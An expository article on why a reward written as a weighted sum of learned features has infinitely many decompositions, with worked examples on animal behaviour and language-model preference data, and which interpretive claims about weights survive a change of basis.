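# Why a reward's split into features and weights is not unique, and what the choice of features does to the recovered weights

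## What does it mean to write a reward as a weighted sum of features?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, a reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is. For a robot or an animal, a situation is a state of the world together with an action. For a language model, it is a prompt together with a response. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum. They pick a few features, each measuring one aspect of the situation, multiply each feature by a number called its weight, and add up the results. When an algorithm has to learn the features as well as the weights, the same reward can be written as infinitely many such sums, with different weights. This matters because many researchers read the weights as a list of what a driver, a mouse or a chatbot user cares about.

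Driving makes a good example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Both authors could drive, and neither felt able to write down the weights. Take just two features, speed as a share of the limit, and "tailgating", which is 1 when the gap to the next car is too short and 0 otherwise. With weights of 2 and −5,

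reward = 2 × speed − 5 × tailgating

A car driving at 90% of the speed limit with a safe gap gets a reward of 1.8, while a car tailgating at the full limit gets 2 − 5 = −3. The weights determine how much of a change in one feature offsets a change in the other.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives several reasons for using a weighted sum rather than a more flexible form, some of them taken from Ng and Russell (2000): sums keep the computation feasible, the features themselves can capture any nonlinearity, and a person can interpret the result.

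### Learning a reward from behaviour

Since people can rarely state their weights, researchers try to infer them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use the recovered reward to teach a machine by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

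Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. A common one is the maximum-entropy policy, which goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and entropy measures how random those choices are. The assumption is that the agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, so it mostly does what pays but not always. For a reward that may change over time, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as

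πₜ(a|s) = exp Qₜ(s, a) / Σ exp Qₜ(s, a′)

Here πₜ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s at time t, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent. Qₜ(s, a) is the long-run value of the action:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + γ · E[ log Σ exp Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

The first term, rₜ(s, a), is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future value, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The expression log Σ exp is a soft maximum, roughly the value of the best next action plus a bonus when several actions are nearly as good. At the last time step there is no future value, so Q equals the reward.

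The exponential follows from the entropy term. Suppose the agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a), which is expected value plus entropy. Maximising this under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one gives log π(a) = Q(a) + constant, so π(a) is proportional to exp Q(a).

An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows what the bonus does. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 split. With no discounting, the road to the second junction has a value higher by log 2, because two good routes continue from it. The model therefore takes that road with probability 2/3, and each route gets probability 1/3. A model that applies the exponential to ordinary values, which count only the best continuation, takes each road at the first junction with probability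 1/2, so routes 1 and 2 get 1/4 each and route 3 gets 1/2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the Boltzmann-rational policy. The two policies are easy to confuse because both have the form exp Q.

An algorithm fits a reward by adjusting it to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible. Ziebart and colleagues did this with over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns, and could express the learned weights as penalties in seconds.

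### Learning a reward from comparisons

For language models the usual data are comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assumes that the chance of each pick depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward function. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Developers fit r to many such picks and then train the language model to produce responses that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

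*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats demonstrations and comparisons as two kinds of human choice. It derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the larger total. When an agent has two actions and no later steps, the maximum-entropy policy is the same model, because it picks the first action with probability exp r₁ / (exp r₁ + exp r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula rearranged.

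### Features written down and features learned

Ziebart and colleagues built their 22 features by hand from the road characteristics in their map data, such as road type and speed, and Abbeel and Ng assumed that the features were known, so in both cases the algorithm only had to find the weights. This works when someone knows which features matter, but experimenters could not specify in advance what the mice in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) found rewarding. The mice moved freely through a labyrinth with 127 nodes, and some were short of water. Their paths suggested that they valued exploration for its own sake as well as water.

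A similar problem arises when people rate chatbot responses. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) argues that personal objectives are often hidden and hard to put into words, and that preset categories such as demographics miss the variation within a group. Its method therefore learns the features from many people's comparisons. A second advantage is that once the features exist, a new user needs only a few weights, which *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) estimates from 10 to 20 answers.

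According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a flexible model struggles to find the right features from demonstrations alone, because demonstrations are meant to teach a robot about the reward rather than the features themselves. The paper proposes learning the features separately, before learning how to combine them. An option between hand-crafting features and learning them is to have a language model extract them from a description of the task, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists all three.

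### One matrix for many contexts

One set of weights is often not enough, because what a mouse wants changes as it gets thirsty, and people disagree with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to both users' preferences scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. The remedy is to share the features and let the weights vary across contexts, where a context is a time step for the mice and a person for the language models.

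All of this fits into one equation, R = UA. The reward matrix R has a row for each situation and a column for each context. Each column of U is a feature, and each column of A holds the weights for one context. Ashwood and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid where an agent's interest in water fades while its interest in home grows. A miniature version has three places (home, water, elsewhere, from top to bottom) and three times (early, middle, late, from left to right):

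```
     R             U           A
[1  2  3]       [1  0]     [1  2  3]
[4  2  1]   =   [0  1]  ×  [4  2  1]
[0  0  0]       [0  0]
```

The first column of U is a "home" feature and the second is a "water" feature. At the water, these features are 0 and 1. Early on, their weights are 1 and 4, so the reward there is 0 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 4. A pair U and A whose product is R is called a decomposition of R. The larger R is, the more numbers a decomposition with two features saves. The full simulation has 25 cells and 50 time steps, so R contains 1,250 rewards, but two features and their weights take only (25 + 50) × 2 = 150 numbers.

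With language models, there are too many possible prompts and responses to write U out, so a neural network computes each row when it is needed. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) starts from an embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and response, and defines each feature as a weighted sum of those numbers. Notation varies between research groups, and the letter R is especially easy to misread.

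| Work | Features (here U) | Weights (here A) | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | goal maps, u | α | time step |
| Shehab and colleagues | U | α | time step |
| Bose and colleagues | reward basis, R | W | person |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | base reward functions, φ | λ | person |
| Eldagla and colleagues | embedding times V | w | person |

Four terms from linear algebra and statistics will recur.

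The *span* of a set of features is all the rewards one can build from them by choosing weights. The home and water features span exactly the rewards that are zero everywhere else, so a reward of 1 for being elsewhere is outside their span.

A *basis* is a set of features that generates a given span and in which no feature is a weighted sum of the others. Home and water form a basis. Adding a third feature, "home or water", leaves the span unchanged, but the three features are not a basis because the third is the sum of the other two.

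The *rank* of R is the smallest number of features whose weighted sums give every column of R. In the example the rank is 2, but if the water weight were always twice the home weight, every column would be a multiple of (1, 2, 0) and the rank would be 1.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a stated kind, under a stated model, would narrow it to a single value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is identifiable from preference data. For example, a preference rate of 73% means a difference of 1. The data can't identify the absolute rewards, because adding 10 to both leaves the preference rate unchanged.

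### Which reward, and which split of it?

In that last example, the ambiguity is in the reward itself. Shehab and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent that moves from A to B may do so because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Skalse and colleagues study how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as central to inverse reinforcement learning. The first question about any learned reward is therefore which rewards fit the data.

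Finding a reward that explains behavior and splitting that reward into features and weights are separate questions, and the second stays open even if the first is answered perfectly. Suppose an experimenter had the exact matrix R for a mouse, giving the reward at every place and moment. The features "home or water" and "water" would rebuild R as well as "home" and "water" do, with different weights. The method of Shehab and colleagues takes the two questions in turn. It first looks for a low-rank reward matrix that explains the observed policy, then extracts a basis for the columns and works out the weights. More data can help with the first step, but the second uses only R.

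Many applications can ignore both ambiguities. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it imitates, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. Odd weights are therefore acceptable in a robot that only has to drive well. But many people now want to interpret the weights, and for them the ambiguities matter. Ashwood and colleagues use time-varying weights to describe what motivates a mouse from one moment to the next, and *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents recovered rewards as insight into what drives an animal's decisions. Eldagla and colleagues want to audit reward models because, they reason, training will encourage in the language model whatever the reward model encodes. The personalisation methods invite comparisons between people, since Shenfeld and colleagues describe a user's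 weights as the importance that user assigns to each base function.

Such a reading has some basis for the taxi drivers, because Ziebart and colleagues defined "left turn" before the fitting began, so its meaning didn't depend on the weight it received. For the mice and the chatbot users, the algorithm supplied the features too, so a reader can't interpret a weight of 4 without knowing what it multiplies.

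## Why does one reward have infinitely many decompositions?

Anyone who changes the features of a reward can change the weights to compensate. Take any invertible K × K matrix M, meaning a square matrix with an inverse, M⁻¹, that undoes its effect. Multiply the features U by M and the weights A by M⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

(UM)(M⁻¹A) = U(MM⁻¹)A = UA = R

Infinitely many matrices are invertible, so R has infinitely many decompositions. When the number of features equals the rank of R, these are the only decompositions. The example below shows how different they can look, and the proof follows it.

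### Three accounts of one animal

Suppose an animal moves between home, water and everywhere else. The home feature is u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and the water feature is u₂ = (0, 1, 0). At three successive times, the weights on home and water are (0.2, 1.0), (0.6, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.2):

```
       R                U              A
[0.2  0.6  1.0]       [1  0]     [0.2  0.6  1.0]
[1.0  0.6  0.2]   =   [0  1]  ×  [1.0  0.6  0.2]
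[ 0    0    0 ]       [0  0]
```

The natural reading is that the animal starts out thirsty and ends up wanting to go home.

Now replace the two features with their sum and their difference. The sum, u₁ + u₂ = (1, 1, 0), is 1 at either landmark. The difference, u₁ − u₂ = (1, −1, 0), is 1 at home and −1 at the water. Call the new weights p and q. The reward at home is p + q and the reward at the water is p − q. Early on these must equal 0.2 and 1.0, so p = 0.6 and q = −0.4. The same calculation gives (0.6, 0) for the middle time and (0.6, 0.4) for the late one. In matrix form,

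```
M = [1   1]        M⁻¹ = [0.5   0.5]
    [1  −1]              [0.5  −0.5]
```

The columns of M are the recipes for the new features, and multiplying the old weights by M⁻¹ gives the new ones.

A third decomposition keeps the home feature and replaces the water feature with u₂ − u₁ = (−1, 1, 0), which is −1 at home and 1 at the water. Only this second feature is nonzero at the water, so its weight equals the reward there, which is 1.0 early on, 0.6 in the middle and 0.2 at the end. The reward at home is the first weight minus the second, so the first weight is 0.2 + 1.0 early on, 0.6 + 0.6 in the middle and 1.0 + 0.2 at the end, which is 1.2 every time.

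| Features | Early | Middle | Late | What the weights suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, u₂ | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.2 | Interest in water fades while interest in home grows |
| u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂ | 0.6, −0.4 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | A constant liking for both landmarks, and a preference between them that swings from water to home |
| u₁, u₂ − u₁ | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.2, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.2 | A constant attachment to home, and a fading urge to be at the water instead |

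All three rows give the same reward in every place at every time, so they predict the same behaviour. But two motives change in the first row, and only one changes in each of the others. A scientist looking for a brain signal of the animal's interest in home would therefore expect the signal to grow fivefold if the first row is right, and to stay level if the third is.

The example has a basis in which one weight stays constant because the original weights always add up to 1.2. With other numbers there might be no such basis, but the weights would still depend on the choice of features.

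### Why the weight on an unchanged feature moves

The home feature is the same column of numbers in the first and third decompositions, but it has a different weight in each. This is because a weight measures how much the reward rises when its feature rises by 1 and *the other features stay the same*. In the first decomposition, the other feature is water, so the home weight is what home is worth. In the third, the other feature is water minus home. If home rises by 1 and water minus home stays the same, water must also rise by 1. The home weight therefore counts both, and early on it is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. Regression coefficients behave the same way when an analyst swaps the other variables in the model.

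An analyst can get almost any trend in the weight on home by changing the second feature. If that feature is water plus c times home, the weight on home becomes the old home weight minus c times the old water weight. With c = 0 it rises from 0.2 to 1.0, with c = −1 it stays at 1.2, and with c = −2 it falls from 2.2 to 1.8 to 1.4. The home feature and the reward are the same in all three cases. A plot titled "weight on home over time" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the rest of the basis.

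### Why there are no other decompositions

Suppose R has rank K and R = UA = U′A′, where U and U′ each have K columns. Then exactly one invertible matrix M satisfies U′ = UM and A′ = M⁻¹A.

The proof first shows that U and U′ have the same span. Every column of R is a weighted sum of the columns of U, so the span of U contains all the columns of R. Those columns span K dimensions, because R has rank K. Since U has only K columns, they must span the same space as the columns of R, and they must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The same argument applies to U′.

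Each column of U′ is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of U, and its coefficients are unique because the columns of U are independent. If the coefficients for each column of U′ form the corresponding column of a matrix M, then U′ = UM, and M is the only matrix that satisfies this equation.

M must be invertible. If it were not, some nonzero vector v would satisfy Mv = 0, and then U′v = UMv = 0. This contradicts the fact that the columns of U′ are independent.

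Because UA = U′A′ = UMA′, we have U(A − MA′) = 0. The columns of U are independent, so A = MA′, or A′ = M⁻¹A, which completes the proof.

The result is standard linear algebra. Krone and Kubjas (2019), in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, start from it and ask how much freedom to choose the factors remains when neither may contain negative numbers.

A language model's features cover an endless supply of prompts and responses, so U has no last row, but the conclusion still holds. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, consider several human labellers whose rewards are different weighted sums of the same hidden features. They need K labellers with linearly independent weights, and K situations with linearly independent feature values. Write f(x) for the list of feature values in situation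 x, and stack the weights of those K labellers as the rows of a square matrix W. If a second model with features f̂ and weights Ŵ gives the same rewards, then W f(x) = Ŵ f̂(x), and therefore

f(x) = W⁻¹Ŵ f̂(x)

for every x. The fixed matrix W⁻¹Ŵ converts one model's features into the other's, however complicated the networks that compute them. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for networks trained on several regression tasks at once, which recover the true features only up to an invertible linear transformation. The same thing happens inside a single network. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) observes that if someone applies an invertible matrix to the output of one layer, the weights of the next layer can reverse it and leave the network's output as it was.

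### How much freedom K² numbers give

A K × K matrix has K² entries. Almost every choice of entries gives an invertible matrix, and each invertible matrix gives a different decomposition. The decompositions of R therefore form a family with K² free numbers, which is 4 for two features and 400 for twenty. Krone and Kubjas describe this family as a smooth set of dimension K².

In the simulated grid, the features and weights contain 150 numbers, of which 4 are free, so only 146 describe the reward. The features take up 50 of the 150, two for each of the 25 cells. According to *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020), specifying the span of r features in d dimensions takes r(d − r) numbers, which here is 2 × 23 = 46. The remaining 4 are the entries of M, which affect every feature and every weight.

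If M starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, slightly adjusting one of its K diagonal entries rescales one feature. Slightly adjusting one of the other K(K − 1) entries mixes a little of one feature into another. Larger changes combine such steps, as the table shows for the animal's two features.

| Change | Rows of M | New features | Weights: early; middle; late |
|---|---|---|---|
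| Reorder | (0, 1), (1, 0) | u₂, u₁ | 1.0, 0.2; 0.6, 0.6; 0.2, 1.0 |
| Rescale | (10, 0), (0, 1) | 10u₁, u₂ | 0.02, 1.0; 0.06, 0.6; 0.1, 0.2 |
| Flip a sign | (−1, 0), (0, 1) | −u₁, u₂ | −0.2, 1.0; −0.6, 0.6; −1.0, 0.2 |
| Rotate by 45° | (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71(u₁ + u₂), 0.71(u₂ − u₁) | 0.85, 0.57; 0.85, 0; 0.85, −0.57 |
| Shear | (1, −1), (0, 1) | u₁, u₂ − u₁ | 1.2, 1.0; 1.2, 0.6; 1.2, 0.2 |

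A shear keeps one feature and adds a multiple of it to another, as in the third account of the animal. The second account used the 45° rotation, with one sign flipped and both features scaled by √2. Reordering, rescaling and sign flips leave each feature recognisable. The home feature, for example, still represents home if an algorithm lists it second or multiplies it by −1. Rotations and shears are the main problem for interpretation because they produce features that blend the old ones.

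A convention can fix all K² numbers by choosing K contexts whose reward columns are linearly independent and requiring their weights to form the identity matrix. Exactly one decomposition satisfies this convention, which Krone and Kubjas use in one of their proofs. For the animal, choosing the early and late times makes the rewards at those times the features, (0.2, 1.0, 0) and (1.0, 0.2, 0). The weights at the early, middle and late times are then (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so the animal appears to drift from an early mood to a late one. Choosing the early and middle times is equally legitimate, but it makes the late weights −1 and 2. The answer is unique in each case only because of the convention.

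### Why more data does not help

Under both the maximum-entropy policy and the Bradley–Terry model, the features and weights affect the data only through their product, R.

Write P(D | U, A) for the probability of a data set D when the features are U and the weights are A. If this probability depends only on UA, then

P(D | UM, M⁻¹A) = P(D | U, A)

for every data set D and every invertible M. The likelihood ratio between two decompositions of the same reward is exactly 1 after ten observations, and it is exactly 1 after ten billion. Suppose a scientist begins by thinking the home-and-water decomposition twice as plausible as the sum-and-difference one. By Bayes' rule, the scientist will still think it twice as plausible at the end, whatever the animal does.

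Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this principle for rewards. If two rewards lead to the same intermediate object, such as the same Q, then anything computed from that object is also the same for both. Here the intermediate object is R, which is the same under both decompositions. The result therefore holds for any statistical method, for questions chosen in light of earlier answers, and for data sets that combine demonstrations with comparisons. Moving the animal to a maze with different walls may help to find R, but it doesn't narrow the choice of M. Neither does adding a person to a preference data set, because the new person's weights change with the basis along with everyone else's.

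Preference comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the theorem applies to a matrix of these differences, with one row per pair of responses. If this matrix also has rank K, the possible choices of M are the same as before.

Researchers who learn features from data have noted this problem, including Shehab and colleagues for their gridworld and Eldagla and colleagues for their reward model. Avoiding it requires something that depends on U or A separately, such as a label for what a feature measures, a restriction on the weights, or a penalty in the fitting objective.

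### One context, or contexts that barely differ

If there is only one context, as in an ordinary reward model fitted to everybody's preferences, R has a single column and its rank is 1. The theorem allows one feature, and M is a single nonzero number, so the feature can only be the reward itself, possibly rescaled or with its sign reversed. For the animal's early reward, the feature could be (0.2, 1.0, 0) with weight 1, (0.1, 0.5, 0) with weight 2, or (−0.2, −1.0, 0) with weight −1. We can't tell from this column alone that home and water are separate concerns.

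One can fit two features to a single column, but then even their span is arbitrary, because any pair will do if its span contains the column. For example, the early reward is 0.2 × home + 1.0 × water, but it is also the sum of (0.2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), where the entries stand for home, water and elsewhere. This second split would mean that the animal has one motive to be away from both landmarks and an equally strong motive not to be, which cancel in the reward.

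We therefore learn the span by observing the reward in different contexts. In the example, three times were enough to show that the reward is always a combination of only home and water. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* proves that recovering the span requires some diversity among tasks, which correspond to contexts here. The proof constructs two sets of features that differ only in a direction the tasks hardly use, so the data hardly distinguish them.

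*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) shows that the span is harder to estimate when contexts are nearly alike. In several standard models, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the task covariance, which measures how strongly the tasks represent their weakest direction. Suppose the animal's weights had been (0.59, 0.61), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.61, 0.59). In the sum-and-difference basis, the second weight would then run from −0.01 to 0.01 instead of from −0.4 to 0.4. R would still have rank 2, and the theorem would still apply if R were known exactly, but the signal in the second direction would be 40 times weaker. With simple averaging, where error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, measuring that direction equally well would take about 1,600 times as much data. Data of this kind can determine the span but still leave M free.

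### More features than the rank

An analyst rarely knows the rank of R in advance. Eldagla and colleagues, for instance, fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 features to the same preferences. When a model has more features than the rank of R, the theorem no longer applies, and the features and weights can vary in two additional ways.

The first arises when the features are linearly dependent. For example, adding a "home or water" feature, (1, 1, 0), to the animal's home and water features makes the set dependent. The weights (0.2, 1.0, 0), (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (−0.8, 0, 1.0) then all give the same early reward. Even with these three features fixed, an analyst can choose weights that make the animal seem to like home or dislike it. The analyst can also choose separately at each time step, so the weights could jump while the reward changed smoothly.

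The second form arises when the features are independent but the reward doesn't need all of them. For example, we can add the meaningless feature (5, 7, 1) with a weight of zero at all times. The reward doesn't constrain this feature, so its numbers could have been different. A shear can then mix it into the other features. Adding it to home gives the features (6, 7, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (5, 7, 1), with early weights of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.2. The reward at home is still 6 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the rewards at the other two places are also unchanged. All three features now have nonzero weights, so a reader can't tell from the weights that one of the features was invented.

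Surplus features can add many free numbers. In the simulated grid, two features left 4 free numbers, and fitting a third feature that is also a combination of home and water raises the count to 56. Each of the three features needs two numbers to describe its mix of home and water, which makes 6. At each of the 50 time steps, three weights have to produce two rewards, which leaves one weight free and adds the other 50. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) derives dimension formulas for products of any number of matrices, of which U times A is the simplest case.

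This is a good reason to look for the reward matrix of lowest rank, as Shehab and colleagues do. Finding it is harder with a limited sample because, as they note, even small errors in the estimated policy can destroy the true reward's low-rank structure.

### Features combined non-linearly

Weighted sums are restrictive, and a neural network could combine the features in a more flexible way. This makes the ambiguity worse. Let g be the function that turns the feature values f(x) into a reward, with a different g for each context. For any invertible map m, including curved ones,

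g(f(x)) = g(m⁻¹(m(f(x))))

The new features are m(f(x)), and the new combining function undoes m and then applies g. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) makes this argument for models that generate data from hidden variables. It uses "indeterminacy set" to mean all the maps that a model's assumptions don't rule out. For a weighted sum with no further restrictions, this set is the invertible matrices. If g can be anything, the set contains every invertible map, and no finite list of numbers can describe them all.

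*SplitJEPA* (2026) gives a curved version of the shear, which adds any smooth function of one hidden variable to another and subtracts it again in the next step. Suppose a chatbot's replies have a quality score h and a length ℓ, measured in hundreds of words, and a new "quality" feature is defined as h + ℓ². A 200-word reply with a quality of 3 now scores 7, and the combining function first subtracts 4. The rewards stay the same, but the feature now mixes quality with length. A weighted sum could not undo this change, because no weights on h + ℓ² and ℓ remove the square while keeping h. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) similarly notes that linear models limit the ambiguity to linear transformations, while non-linear models allow those and many more.

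A non-linear form that the analyst fixes in advance can instead reduce the number of decompositions. Suppose the model passes each feature through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, before multiplying it by its weight. A change of basis now has to give the same result whether it comes before or after tanh. This rules out doubling a feature, since tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x), and it also rules out mixing features. It still allows changing a feature's sign, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and reordering the features. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017) gives sign changes and reordering as the linear changes that remain for tanh networks. With two features, that leaves eight possibilities instead of infinitely many. This reduction depends on the assumption that people or animals really do combine their concerns through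 tanh, which behaviour can support only to the extent that other forms fit the data worse.

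## Which statements about a reward change with the basis, and which do not?

Whether a statement about a learned reward is true does not depend on the basis if the statement can be checked from the reward matrix R alone, because changing the basis does not change R. If checking it requires the features U or the weights A separately, the statement may be true in one basis and false in another, even though both bases fit the data equally well. The table sorts the most common statements by this test.

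| Quantity | Same in every basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of each situation in each context | Yes | It is an entry of R |
| Predicted choices | Yes | They depend only on rewards |
| Optimal policy | Yes | It depends only on rewards and the environment |
| Span of the features | Yes | M mixes the features, and M⁻¹ unmixes them |
| Rank | Yes | It is a property of R |
| A person's reward direction | Yes | M and M⁻¹ cancel |
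| Linear relations between the weights of different contexts | Yes | M⁻¹ acts on every context in the same way |
| Size of a weight | No | Doubling a feature halves its weight |
| Sign of a weight | No | Reversing a feature reverses it |
| Rank order of the weights | No | Rescaling one feature can reorder them |
| A weight of zero | No | Mixing features can create or remove it |
| Sparsity (how many weights are zero) | No | The same reason |
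| Cosine or distance between two people's weights | No | M⁻¹ stretches and shears the space of weights |
| A learned feature's resemblance to a named concept | No | M replaces the feature |

In the model of Eldagla and colleagues, the features are the columns of a matrix V, which has a row for each of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding. Multiplying V by a person's weights w gives the reward direction Vw, a list of 4,096 numbers that is all one needs to score a response for that person. A change of basis doesn't affect Vw, so the paper reports it rather than the columns of V. The appendix points out that one could choose M to give a column any cosine with a concept vector without changing any prediction.

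The three accounts of the animal that moves between home and water illustrate most of the "no" rows. Changing the basis changed the size of the animal's weight on home, which of its two weights was larger, and whether a weight ever reached zero or turned negative.

Sparse weights are easy to arrange for a few people. Using K people's linearly independent rewards as the features gives each of them a single nonzero weight, as if each cared about only one thing. In most other bases, the same people have no zero weights. The claim that some basis makes hundreds of people's weights sparse at once is much stronger. Whether it is true is a fact about R, because the answer doesn't depend on which basis the analyst started from.

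Some statements about how weights change over time also don't depend on the basis. The animal's middle weights are the average of its early and late weights in all three bases. If the weights stay constant for an hour and then change, they change at the same moment in every basis. A scientist can therefore say when an animal's goals changed, and whether they later returned to what they had been, without choosing a basis, but has to choose one to say which goal changed.

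It often helps to restate a claim about weights as a claim about rewards. The claim "this person's weight on politeness is −0.2" depends on what the other features are, but the claim "of two equally long replies, this person gives the politer one the lower reward" holds whatever the features are, as long as politeness and length are measured independently of the model.

### How similar are two people?

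Researchers often compare two lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose one person's reward is the feature u₁ and another's is u₂. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, so the two rewards appear to have nothing in common.

Now keep u₁ and replace u₂ with −9u₁ + 10u₂. The first person's weights are still (1, 0). The second person's are (0.9, 0.1), because 0.9u₁ + 0.1(−9u₁ + 10u₂) = u₂. The cosine is now

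0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.994

and the two people appear almost identical. Neither person's reward has changed for any response.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the item. Rescaling alone, applied to the hidden features, changed the cosines. In one case they solved exactly, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. One remedy they propose is to compute cosines from the predicted scores instead.

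For rewards, this means comparing what two people's rewards do across situations. Let p list how often each situation occurs. A person with weights w has rewards Uw, and a person with weights w′ has rewards Uw′. The covariance of the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

(Uw)ᵀ Σ (Uw′) = wᵀ G w′, where G = UᵀΣU

Here ᵀ turns a column into a row, and Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part of Σ averages the product of the two rewards over situations, and the second subtracts the product of their averages. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

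wᵀGw′ / √(wᵀGw · w′ᵀGw′)

This looks like a cosine with G inserted. After a change of basis, G becomes MᵀGM, and the new covariance is

(M⁻¹w)ᵀ (MᵀGM) (M⁻¹w′) = wᵀGw′

so the correlation is the same in every basis.

In the example, suppose that u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. G is then the identity matrix, and the correlation between the two people is 0. For the features u₁ and −9u₁ + 10u₂,

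```
G = [ 1   −9]
    [−9  181]
```

With weights of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the covariance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, as before. The cosine of 0.994 was misleading because it treated two strongly correlated features as perpendicular.

An analyst can also choose features that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, which is called whitening. G is then the identity, and the plain cosine gives the right answer. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes whitening as one way to fix the coordinates of a neural network's hidden layer. Whitening still leaves many possible bases, which differ by rotations and reflections. Switching between them changes the individual weights but preserves every cosine and distance between people.

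We can't list every situation for a language model, but the same formula works with V in place of U. Σ is then the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how widely the responses in the data spread along each direction and which directions vary together. For preference data, it makes sense to compute Σ from the differences between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt, because the data contain no other information about the reward.

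Leaving out Σ can greatly change how similar two reward directions appear, even in a fixed basis. Eldagla and colleagues compared the reward direction they fitted to a whole population with the original reward model's direction. On one dataset, PRISM, the cosine between them was about 0.01, but the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.63. On the other dataset, the cosine was 0.05 and the correlation 0.75. Two nearly perpendicular directions can still rank responses similarly if responses vary far more along some directions of the embedding than along others.

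The correlation between two rewards is the same in every basis, but it depends on which situations are counted. Suppose one animal has a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, and another has a reward of 1 at the water and 0 elsewhere. If home and water are the only places and count equally, the correlation between their rewards is −1. If "elsewhere" is a third place with equal weight, the correlation is −0.5. If "elsewhere" makes up 98% of situations, it is about −0.01. The analyst has to decide which situations are relevant.

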